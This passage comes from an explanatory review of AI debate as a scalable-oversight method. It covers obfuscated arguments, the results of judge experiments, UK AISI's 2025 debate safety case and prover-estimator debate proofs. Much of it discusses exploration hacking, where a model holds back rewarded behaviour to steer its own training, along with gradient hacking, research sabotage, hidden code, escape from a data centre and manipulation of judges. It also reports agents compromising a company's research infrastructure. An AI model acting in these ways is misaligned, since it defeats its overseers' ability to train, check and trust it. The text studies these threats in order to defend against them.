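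They had no fix. If the debaters have realistic limits on their computing power, the class of problems the judge can safely decide shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the problems where a judge making random checks could verify a written proof of manageable length. Debate was meant to make arguments trustworthy even when they were far too long to write out, and under these limits it doesn't. Barnes and Christiano thought amplification might have the same weakness, since a person could split a question into smaller ones that the model cannot answer.

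### What exposed the flaw

The complete scheme made a claim precise enough to test, that an honest debater would have a systematic advantage over a liar. People found the failure by playing the whole game, and would probably have missed it by studying one part. Judges tested only on checking single steps would have done well, because almost every step in an obfuscated argument is true. The flaw was in an assumption about how the parts fit together. The judging rule needed debaters who could find the error in any bad argument, and the theorem had met this requirement by assuming unlimited computing power.

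Several years earlier, Geoffrey Irving (first author on the 2018 paper) and others had pointed out that debate might fail where optimal play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano claimed to add only the observation that a dishonest person debating in ordinary language can often create such a situation and make it look like honest argument. This was still useful to know, because a weakness limited to cryptographic puzzles might never matter, but they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying.

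The evidence is limited because the team did not publish a failure rate or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The debaters were people, and a trained model might be better or worse at hiding a mistake. The team also tested only the game at the centre of the full proposal, not the training or deployment.

The finding led Barnes and Christiano to look for ways of trusting what models learn from data without checking every step. They thought they would now learn more from theory or experiments on models than from further human debates. In 2025 other researchers designed prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, and UK AISI based a safety case on it.

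### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Later experiments mostly tested a narrower question, whether reading a debate helps a judge choose the right answer. Many used multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The questions have clear answers, but the stories take a long time to read.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer, then gave 194 crowdworkers 90 seconds with the story and the arguments. The workers did best when they saw only the quotations the writers had picked out. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added counter-arguments and allowed more time. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with the arguments and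 74.8% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Debate did better when the judges could see only short quotations from the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) recruited members of New York University's debate team and let judges ask questions and decide when to stop. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge talks to a single adviser who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) used language models as debaters and picked the most persuasive of 16 attempts at each argument. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained a small model to win debates.

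| Debaters | Judges | Accuracy alone | With one adviser | With a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to debate (Arnesen and colleagues) | Language model | Not tested | 68% | 77% |

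The one row without a gain probably reflects how badly GPT-4 argued in 2023. It repeated quotations, and as an adviser it lied so unconvincingly that judges were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). Dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time.

Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers became more persuasive. The result for debate was encouraging because training would push models towards persuasion. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, even though nobody rewarded them for helping the judge find the truth.

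It is less clear that the debaters were refuting each other's lies, which was the original reason for expecting debate to work. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches for both sides from advisers who had never seen each other's arguments. The judge's accuracy was 75% with these speeches and 77% with real debates. One-round debates, which had no replies, did as well as two-round debates. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the judge seeing the evidence for both answers side by side.

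These stories are also an easy test of how debate handles obfuscated arguments, because the judge could trust that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues pointed out that without this guarantee, a liar could invent a different story. Arnesen and colleagues warned that stronger models might still find arguments that confuse the judge.

The gain did not carry over reliably to tasks without a hidden text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and judges of varying ability decided. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. But on text questions where judge and debaters had the same information, a GPT-3.5 judge did somewhat better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed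 no clear difference, and the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone. Even on the hidden-text tasks, judges did best when they could read the text themselves.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that training the judges might help, because models have more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. They also tried letting the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. When it chose the wrong answer, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate than with a lone adviser. However, a debate also made judges slightly more likely to reject the answer when it was right.

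More recent work has continued to test debaters that are more capable than the judge, but without hiding a text from the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides before people who were not experts in the subject and before less capable models. Debate helped the people correct their judgments but did not help the models correct theirs.

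## The 2025 safety case for debate

A company that wanted to rely on debate would need to know whether it helps judges, whether training produces debaters that play well, and what happens when the deployed system makes a mistake. In May 2025, four researchers at UK AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, tried to write down everything that would have to be true for relying on debate to be safe. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), leaves gaps where the evidence did not exist.

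Earlier safety case sketches relied mostly on test results, for example to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability. The debate sketch relies on theory about what debate training does to a model. UK AISI said it made this change because alignment is harder to test than ability, and because experience in other industries suggests that a safety case should explain how the system works.

### An adviser and an offline research agent

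The imagined system does AI research inside an AI company, slightly better than people do. The company runs two copies. One is an adviser that helps staff plan research but cannot run code, and the company records and monitors its conversations. The other is an agent in an offline data centre. Staff send it a question, let it use the computers there as it likes for perhaps 12 hours, and get back something like a research paper. They then reset the whole data centre. Each session would replace one or two weeks of human work.

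One sample question is how a system that operates a computer should decide which context to store for reuse. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that require value judgements because they want subjects where people's errors are less systematic. The harm they examine most closely is sabotage, such as faked data or a false result.

The company trains the system with prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. After the system starts work, debaters argue over whether each answer is true and whether each action is the right next step, and the company retrains the system on the verdicts at regular intervals. A version of the model trained to assess papers also debates each finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

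The developer then has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, so neither debater could gain much by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium the system is mostly correct. It makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Once the system is at work, its error rate does not rise above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. The setting can tolerate errors at that rate.

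The safety case works only if all four claims are true. For example, a game that rewards the truth doesn't help if training never produces good players, and a 1% error rate is too high if a single error could ruin the company.

UK AISI calls this kind of argument an *asymptotic guarantee*, meaning a proof that a process will produce a system with some property if it gets enough data, training time and other resources. It expected experiments on current models to be too weak on their own as evidence about much more capable systems, and full formal verification to be too hard.

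### How much a few mistakes can cost

The argument only works in a *low-stakes setting*, where a few bad decisions cannot cause great harm before retraining corrects them. Buhl and colleagues take the idea, and a formula for it, from a 2021 essay by Christiano. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions between one retraining and the next, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system can be kept to the order of

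ρk√T

Retraining makes high-loss decisions rarer over time, so the total loss grows with the square root of T. Without correction, the worst case would be ρT, the maximum loss on every decision.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one bad decision costs at most £1,000. In millions of pounds, ρ is then 0.001. Ignoring the constant that the formula leaves out, the bound looks like this:

| Decisions between retrainings (k) | Total decisions (T) | Bound (£ million) | Worst case (£ million) |
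| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

The bound is a tenth of the worst case with retraining every ten decisions, but ten times the worst case with retraining every thousand. It is informative only when k is smaller than √T, so a company planning a short deployment would have to retrain very often.

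Debate would not give a perfect training objective. For a system that still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases, Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

ρk√T + ρε′T

If ε′ is 1% and k is 10, the extra term adds only £100,000 over 10,000 decisions. Over a million decisions it adds £10 million, as much as the first term, and after that it is the larger of the two. Faster retraining does not reduce it. Safety in a long deployment therefore depends mostly on the accuracy of the debate game and on keeping ρ small.

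### Whether training finds the equilibrium

To support the claim about training, a developer would have to show that good debaters exist and are practical to run, that training has converged, and that it has converged to the right solution. A proof could establish that such debaters exist. Shrinking gains from further training would suggest convergence. But training can converge to a point where no small change helps either debater, even though a very different strategy would do better.

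The evidence that training can find the right equilibrium is weak, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. Computers can quickly find equilibria in certain games where one player moves first and a table can list every situation, but there are too many possible debates to list. Developers would train the debaters by gradient descent, which may not find an equilibrium in a realistic time. Another reason for doubt is that turning a model's intuitions into explicit arguments could take an enormous tree of subclaims, as it did with experts' intuitions about the physics puzzles.

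Buhl and colleagues guessed that the most important obstacle would be *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids rewarded behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce it. This could work because reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument but never use it, to keep people from learning about it. The reward would level off, and training would look finished to the developers.

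They called their view that this is the main danger "mostly a hunch" and left the space for evidence blank. They also had no good evidence against the more ordinary possibility that training gets stuck. But they dismissed *gradient hacking*, in which a model uses knowledge of the training process to control how training changes it, because they thought a slightly superhuman system probably could not do it.

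To rule out exploration hacking, a developer would need an *exploration guarantee*, meaning evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Nobody knew how to get one, and the sketch lists this as a major gap. It also lists some early ideas. One is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly fell, that would be some evidence that it had not been holding back. Another is to take many attempts from a trusted model and use the best score to estimate how much reward the model in training should be able to find.

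This framing helps because researchers disagree about how to define scheming, let alone detect it. If the reward is mostly right, a developer only has to determine whether the model is forgoing reward, not what hidden goals it has.

A critic who discussed the sketch with its authors thought this moved most of the difficulty elsewhere without reducing it. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but would never guess. The model would earn a reward for revealing the password, but ordinary exploration would never lead it to do so. A guarantee covering such cases would have to make the model reveal anything it knows that people can verify, which the critic considered almost as hard as alignment as a whole. Christiano's diamond vault raises much the same difficulty. The critic also expected debaters to keep improving with more training, in which case a developer could not rely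 on shrinking gains to decide when to stop.

The critic asked for a worst-case guarantee, but agreed that developers could probably handle particular kinds of exploration hacking at particular levels of ability. The system in the sketch is only slightly superhuman, so a weaker guarantee might be enough. But Buhl and colleagues do not say how weak it could be, so researchers have no clear target.

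### Whether the winning answers are true

The system needs debate because nobody can check its hardest answers directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary full procedure, in which a judge considers every branch of the tree of arguments instead of just one. A developer would have to show that debate reaches nearly the same verdicts as the full procedure, and that those verdicts are mostly true.

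Obfuscated arguments could lead debate to a different answer from the full procedure it approximates, because the full procedure would expose a flaw that neither debater can find. Prover-estimator debate is meant to make such arguments a losing strategy, but its proof was unpublished when the safety case sketch came out.

The new protocol also needs *stability*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the final answer. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent subclaims are all true. If each subclaim has a probability of 100%, the conclusion is certain, but if each has a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability drops to about 37%. By contrast, a conclusion supported by several independent arguments, each sufficient on its own, would barely change.

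Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show that real research questions are stable, so they left the evidence for this claim blank, as they did in one other place. Unstable questions would reduce the protocol's usefulness more than its safety, because the protocol gives no answer to them. UK AISI's agenda gives a reason to expect many such questions. Debaters often restate a problem before presenting evidence, and if the restatement is wrong, the evidence that follows is wasted.

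Another weakness of prover-estimator debate is that it doesn't handle ambiguous terms, a problem older than the 2020 one it was meant to solve. Barnes and Christiano had dealt with such terms by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent, but the newer protocol has no such rule. A prover could define a term differently in two subclaims, and judges who saw only the ends of the argument might accept both. Buhl and colleagues hoped that a later version could combine the two solutions.

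The judges may also be wrong. Random mistakes should even out over a long training run, but consistent ones would not. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges would decide most of the debates, so a developer would have to show both that the people are reliable and that the model copies them faithfully, without colluding with the system in training. Tests in mathematics could compare people's verdicts with known answers, though people who judge proofs well may judge research plans badly. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

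In a comment on the problem, Irving separated the question of whether the full procedure would be safe even with small errors from the question of whether debate training produces something close to that procedure. Systematic bias can make the procedure unsafe regardless of how training goes. Irving's example was automated safety research, where people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. A judge with that bias would reward the agent for writing optimistic papers about safety.

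A commenter on the sketch raised a related worry that debaters could lead judges, by accident or as manipulation, to questions unlike any they had considered before. People handle such questions slowly and often badly. UK AISI proposes assuming that judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. The protocol would then check whether errors in the worst possible places could reverse the answer, and report uncertainty if they could. This still assumes that the share is small. It would also leave some important questions unanswered, and a developer might then lose ground to a competitor with a less careful system.

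### Whether the setting would hold

Buhl and colleagues discuss only briefly the claim that errors do not grow during deployment, because constant retraining is supposed to prevent that growth. The developer would mainly have to show that retraining happens often enough and reaches every copy of the model.

The safety case also claims that the setting tolerates errors. The agent could do harm by writing false papers, hiding malicious code in what it sends out, or escaping from the data centre, but the sketch works through only the false papers. It assumes that every error does as much damage as possible. The argument then depends on how many bad actions successful sabotage would take and whether the agent could manage that many in one session.

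An average error rate doesn't show how bad actions are distributed across sessions. If the agent takes 1,000 actions per session and 1% of them are bad on average, it takes 1,000 bad actions over 100 sessions. It could take ten in every session or all 1,000 in one. UK AISI's agenda acknowledges that the worst case is a model that can choose where its errors fall. The sketch relies on retraining to prevent a session from going that badly, and on the reset to keep the agent from spreading a plan over several sessions. Copies of one model might still coordinate without exchanging messages, because they reason alike.

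An agent might sabotage research without making an error. A paper can mislead without containing a false statement, and a question about how to design an experiment usually has many acceptable answers. An agent could consistently pick the acceptable answer that suited a hidden aim. UK AISI has proposed research on "unexploitable search", which would prevent this by making the model choose at random among good answers.

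One author agreed with a sceptical reader that the claim about the setting was the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might talk staff out of following the rules, or tamper with the retraining inside the data centre. The author called this claim a stopgap, because the team wanted to move on to high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument. The stopgap probably needs more work, since the OpenAI agents that compromised the company's research infrastructure in 2026 were far less isolated than the agent in the sketch.

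The loss bound has a further problem because it requires that no single decision can do much harm. One false paper about the safety of the next model could do great harm if the company acted on it, however secure the data centre was. The repeated debates over each finished paper are meant to prevent this, but their judges have the same blind spots as the judges in training. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

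### A list of problems for other people

UK AISI wanted the sketch mainly to identify neglected problems that many groups could work on in parallel. It planned to turn the gaps into well-defined problems in established fields, then pay specialists who had never worked on alignment to solve them.

Stability is one example of how this could work. In some areas of computer science, there are already theorems for turning an unstable computation into a stable one. UK AISI asked whether similar theorems could cover arguments in ordinary language, and a theorist could start on that question without a view about scheming or superintelligence. According to the agenda, most of its problems do not depend on progress elsewhere, and those already listed could occupy ten times as many theorists.

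As UK AISI acknowledged, the problems were not new, and researchers were already writing about exploration hacking before the sketch appeared. The sketch clarified what a researcher may assume. For example, someone working on exploration hacking can assume that the reward is mostly right, while someone designing the debate game can assume that the debaters play it well. This clarification is useful, but it leaves open whether both assumptions can hold in the same system.

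Writing the sketch changed at least one author's view of the inner alignment problem. In a reply under the agenda, a team member, probably Irving, wrote that the work had suggested exploration hacking might be a larger share of the problem than they had thought, which they found encouraging because exploration hacking might be tractable. This is a modest result reported by one person, but a complete design is supposed to produce this kind of shift in priorities.

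The reply was to a commenter who did not expect debate to succeed but thought work on many of its subproblems would be useful anyway. This is clearly true of exploration hacking, which could undermine any method that uses reinforcement learning, and of systematic human error, which affects any method with human judges. Theorems about prover-estimator debate would be worth much less without the protocol. The commenter also thought the list should include how an AI system could safely develop concepts like systematic human error from rough beginnings. Nearly every error turns out to be systematic under a detailed enough model of human error, so researchers may never be able to define the concept completely before they use it.

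### What people have worked on since

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers backed by governments, companies and charities. Its call for proposals listed the sketch as recommended reading and turned several of the gaps into research questions. On stability, UK AISI asked for experiments on how small changes affect oversight methods in practice, and said it knew of no earlier work on this. It warned applicants not to read the list of questions as a ranking. Many concerned debate because UK AISI's teams and their collaborators had worked on it, and proposals on other subjects were welcome. A list made this way is most detailed around the proposal its makers started with, and without the warning it could have drawn money towards debate for that reason alone.

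The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund shortlisted 101 and chose 60, and new partners raised the total available from £15 million to £27 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

The announcement describes three of the projects, and one is directly relevant to a gap in the sketch. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The claim about equilibrium depends on being able to predict where training will end up, and this algorithm could make that easier. They do not yet know whether it works at a meaningful scale.

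The other two have looser links. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a design called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules, incentives and memory could shape the behaviour of AI systems. The fund therefore supported alternatives to debate as well as repairs to it. This makes its portfolio less dependent on one scheme, but also weaker evidence that the sketch guided the funding.

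UK AISI first announced that another round would open in summer 2026. According to a later update on the fund's website, a similar programme was unlikely that year, but the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Researchers inside and outside the fund have made progress on some of the problems. The promised proof appeared in 2025 and shows that prover-estimator debate can avoid obfuscated arguments under certain conditions. Because stability is one of those conditions, the proof does not fill the gap that Buhl and colleagues left for it. Irving has said that most oversight experiments since the original work were too small or too limited to detect obfuscated arguments, so it is hard to know how often they would arise.

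UK AISI's list also included deliberately building models that practise exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) built some that resisted training, found that monitors could detect simple forms of the behaviour, and showed that leading models can reason about it when they know enough about their training. The researchers had taught these models to resist, so the experiment does not show how likely a model is to start resisting by itself. Detecting simple cases also does not provide an exploration guarantee. On the evidence so far, all four main gaps (exploration hacking, stability, human error and whether training finds the equilibrium) remain open.

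Irving and Pfau, who worked on the sketch, have since helped found a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported in June that members of UK AISI's alignment team were founding it with researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Resolution plans to pursue many lines of research at once because its founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed.

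Those lines still include debate and the question about training that the sketch left unanswered. According to Resolution's launch statement, debate would be useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them. The founders hope that learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, can help predict which equilibria training will reach. The sketch had already named learning theory as a possible source of exploration guarantees, and Resolution is now working on that link between the two fields. The founders say their experience of working together was a key reason for the merger.

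Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports funding several times larger than that of the whole Alignment Project, though $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. The money will go mostly to researchers in one organisation. In 2025, UK AISI expected outside specialists to solve most of the problems separately, without needing to understand the full argument for debate. Resolution's founders now argue that partial results in one field often fill gaps in another, and that groups which exchange ideas only every six months would have very few chances to find these connections before superintelligence arrives.

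## Prover-estimator debate: a proof and its first training runs

UK AISI's safety case relied on a form of debate that nobody had used to train a model and whose proof was still unpublished. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published the proof in June 2025, a month after the safety case. Three other computer scientists found and fixed an error in it, then joined the paper as co-authors. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version. Most of the training experiments that followed in 2026 used simpler games.

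### How the game works

In the 2020 game, an honest debater who faced an obfuscated argument had to name the false step. Prover-estimator debate only requires that debater to say how likely each step is to be true. The prover, Alice, answers the question, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that she is right. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
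2. She splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The rules work out what Bob's new probabilities imply for the claim and compare this with his earlier figure. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
5. She picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

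In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses based on how far Bob's probability was from the verdict and whether she correctly said it was too high or too low. She also gets a small starting reward if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare an obfuscated argument to one giant function that contains all the logic for a task. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer and a reviewer may both be unable to say where they are.

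Suppose, as a simplified version of this, that Alice has written a program in four parts and claims that it works. One part has a bug. Both debaters can tell that there is a bug, but not where. In the older game, Bob would have to choose a part to attack and would find the bug one time in four. Here he says that the program has no chance of working, that exactly one part is faulty, and that each part has a 75% chance of being sound. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She picks a part, and the judge checks it:

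| Alice says that 75% is | Part is sound (3 in 4) | Part is faulty (1 in 4) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too low | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Too high | −0.25 | +0.75 | 0 |
| About right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever she says, she averages zero. She also misses the starting reward, which would be 1/16 with suitable settings for this example. She would have received it if she had written a working program and Bob had said so.

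Alice could still gain points if she knew where the bug was and Bob did not. She would pick the faulty part, say that 75% was too high, and gain 0.75. The proof therefore assumes that Bob can draw on every skill Alice has. Irving told a reader that the debaters would be the same model or similar ones, and that the result would not hold if Alice were a much stronger model. This is an interface assumption that the training has to satisfy, so a developer would have to make sure that one debater cannot hide what it knows from the other.

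### Why some true answers lose

Now suppose the program has 100 parts, all of them sound, and Alice can confirm each one. Bob falsely says that the program cannot work, that exactly one part is faulty, and that each part has a 99% chance of being sound. His answers are again consistent. Alice picks a part, says that 99% is too low, and gains 0.01 when the judge agrees. With the same settings as before, Bob's lie deprives her of the starting reward of 0.0625, so he benefits from lying.

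As in the older game, this debate almost always looks the same as one about a program with a single hidden bug, so any rule that rewards Alice in one case also rewards her in the other.

The stability condition excludes such arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If all q subclaims must be true, the errors can add up, and ρ equals q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, someone would have to overturn a quarter of those to remove the majority. That gives ρ = 4, regardless of the number of studies.

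### The theorem

The theorem has two halves. In the first, Alice is honest, her argument is stable, and she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. If the debate has d levels of subclaims, her expected reward is then at least

1/ρᵈ⁺¹

no matter how capable Bob is. The second half covers every strategy Alice might use, including obfuscation. For each one, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

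P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. In the four-part example, ρ is 4 and d is 1, so an honest Alice gets at least 0.0625. An Alice who is right only 60% of the time gets at most 0.0375 plus the margin, so she would do better to be right more often.

From this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive that, at equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly if she settles on a strategy first, Bob replies with nearly his best one, and the conditions almost always hold.

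The reward for honesty shrinks quickly in long debates, so developers might need around ρᵈ debates to get a useful training signal. With ten levels, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 2 and about a million if ρ is 4. Bob's computation also grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split claims into only a few pieces at a time. Splitting the 100-part program into small groups over several rounds would not help, because ρᵈ would still be at least 100 and the debate would save nothing over checking every part.

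The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not how to train him. It constructs him by starting with equal probabilities for every possibility, looking for any way Alice could tell his estimates from the truth, correcting them, and repeating. This takes surprisingly few corrections, but each one requires the true answers, which would take an exponential amount of computation to find, so nobody can run the procedure. The safety case's question of whether training reaches the equilibrium therefore remains open.

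### What the proof makes safe

Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without stability, some true answers lose, but a good enough Bob can still stop false answers from winning on average.

"Safe" here means only that developers can tell when training has failed. If Alice cannot find a stable argument for the truth, the game does not reward her for telling it, and training may not make her truthful. Developers would notice because her average reward would stay below a known level. But this check is reliable only if Bob plays well, since Alice can also earn a high reward against a badly trained Bob. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it does not cover any single answer, including the one a company may care about most.

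The error in the first version was also in its definition of stability, which limited changes in the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones. The theorem does not follow from that definition. The corrected definition limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. The 2025 announcement also reported a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but the corrected paper does not include this result. UK AISI had planned its safety case around the theorem before outsiders could check it. Because the claim was precise, specialists could find and repair the mistake without redesigning the rest of the scheme.

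### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who found the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the technical work but argued that it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. A judge can always keep out false arguments by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty in 2020 was telling long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading and expected the authors to change it. The corrected version kept the title, though according to its abstract the protocol "mitigates" the problem under certain assumptions.

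Irving agreed with her. He and Brown-Cohen had already written that they had found one route to stability but had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments. Jacob Pfau, who worked on the safety case, thought the result should still matter to many people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because they had not realised that such arguments threatened only usefulness.

Barnes has the stronger case on the practical question, because a research agent is not much help if its overseers have to throw out most of its correct findings. But besides rejecting suspicious arguments, the protocol accepts stable ones and defines what makes an argument stable. Barnes herself suggested that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

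To look for stable arguments in research, Pfau proposed a debate about whether a textbook uses one particular theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge would not. Checking the mathematics would not settle the question, because a dishonest debater could offer a different valid proof. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

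### Protocols that followed

Theorists have since found that better rules cannot avoid much of the stability problem. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), after Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick a subclaim for the next round. The paper proves that no protocol can require much less work from the debaters on the same question, as long as the theory treats human judgement as a black box that only returns answers. To do better, researchers would have to use some knowledge of how people judge.

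The judge's workload looks less worrying. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to read very little of a well-designed debate. For a calculation with a million basic steps, about 23 bits of the transcript are enough.

Another group of protocols drops the second debater. Debate assumes that one debater argues for the truth, and developers may not have a model they trust to do that. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines whether a single untrusted prover could convince a weak checker even when the task depends on human judgement. This is impossible for arbitrary tasks. According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), researchers had so far got around the limit by assuming either an honest opponent or a robust computation, whose result stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong.

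*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the second route more efficient. The prover works through the whole task and records an answer for every human judgement it involves. The checker asks about one entry, restores the prover to a copy saved before the question, and asks about another. A lying prover cannot adapt its answers to the other questions because it doesn't remember them. The checker confirms at a few points that the result follows from the record, then compares a random sample of entries with real human judgements. If the task can tolerate 5% wrong judgements, the result can be false only if more than 5% of the entries are false, and a sample of 60 would include at least one false entry about 95% of the time.

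In the test, a program that recognises digits from six pixels stood in for the human. The largest task used 67 million of its judgements, and the checker typically needed fewer than 80 of them. The prover took about 60 times as long as doing the calculation directly.

The method fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind. The agent in UK AISI's safety case works with files across a whole data centre, so a developer would have to save and restore all of them. Robustness is much the same requirement as stability, and a proof in which every step matters fails both. Neither protocol helps a developer find out which research questions meet the requirement.

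### Training the full game with small models

In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Hannah Guan and Charles Hou of Harvard were the first to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and the same set of story questions as many earlier debate experiments. Two more capable models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaims by majority vote.

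Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator trained every round to bring its probabilities closer to the verdicts, and the prover trained every fifth round. Neither learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Longer runs with 3B and 8B models gave similar results, and the 8B run took four days. In a sample debate from the 3B model, the subclaims were mostly unrelated to each other or to the original claim, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%.

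Guan and Hou's experiment does not support their strong conclusion that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with the way models learn, and that the failure was not merely a matter of scale. They write that the models converged on degenerate strategies, but their own measurements show that the prover, which had at most 20 updates in the main run, barely changed from its starting point. With so little learning, the experiment can't show where more training would lead.

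The setup also failed to meet the theorem's conditions before training began. Alice has to know the answers to her own subclaims, but this prover could not reliably write relevant subclaims. The estimator trained on accuracy alone, without the opposing reward that the protocol gives it, so the game differed somewhat from the one in the proof. Guan and Hou planned to compare the protocol with ordinary debate and with direct answers, but report no results for either comparison. They acknowledge that the models were small, the debates shallow and the rewards noisy, and that they did not test obfuscated arguments.

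Showing a structural mismatch would require a model that can already play the game competently when prompted and then gets worse with training. The experiment is more useful for identifying prerequisites. Before the prover and estimator train against each other, Guan and Hou suggest checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then that the prover can split claims sensibly, then that the estimator can learn from fixed examples. These checks are ordinary component research that the safety case had not specified.

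The general worry has better support in theory. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier proofs mostly assume debaters already know how the judge decides. They instead study debaters who have to learn this from one verdict at a time. In some cases, competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. In some of their examples, debaters who would make ten mistakes with a perfect judge make on the order of ten mistakes for every wrong verdict. These constructed examples show that good incentives do not guarantee learning, but they do not show how often learning fails in practice.

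### Simpler games with more capable models

Other teams dropped the probabilities and the repeated splitting. In their games, a proposer writes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The proposer chooses its own answer, whereas Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater an answer to defend.

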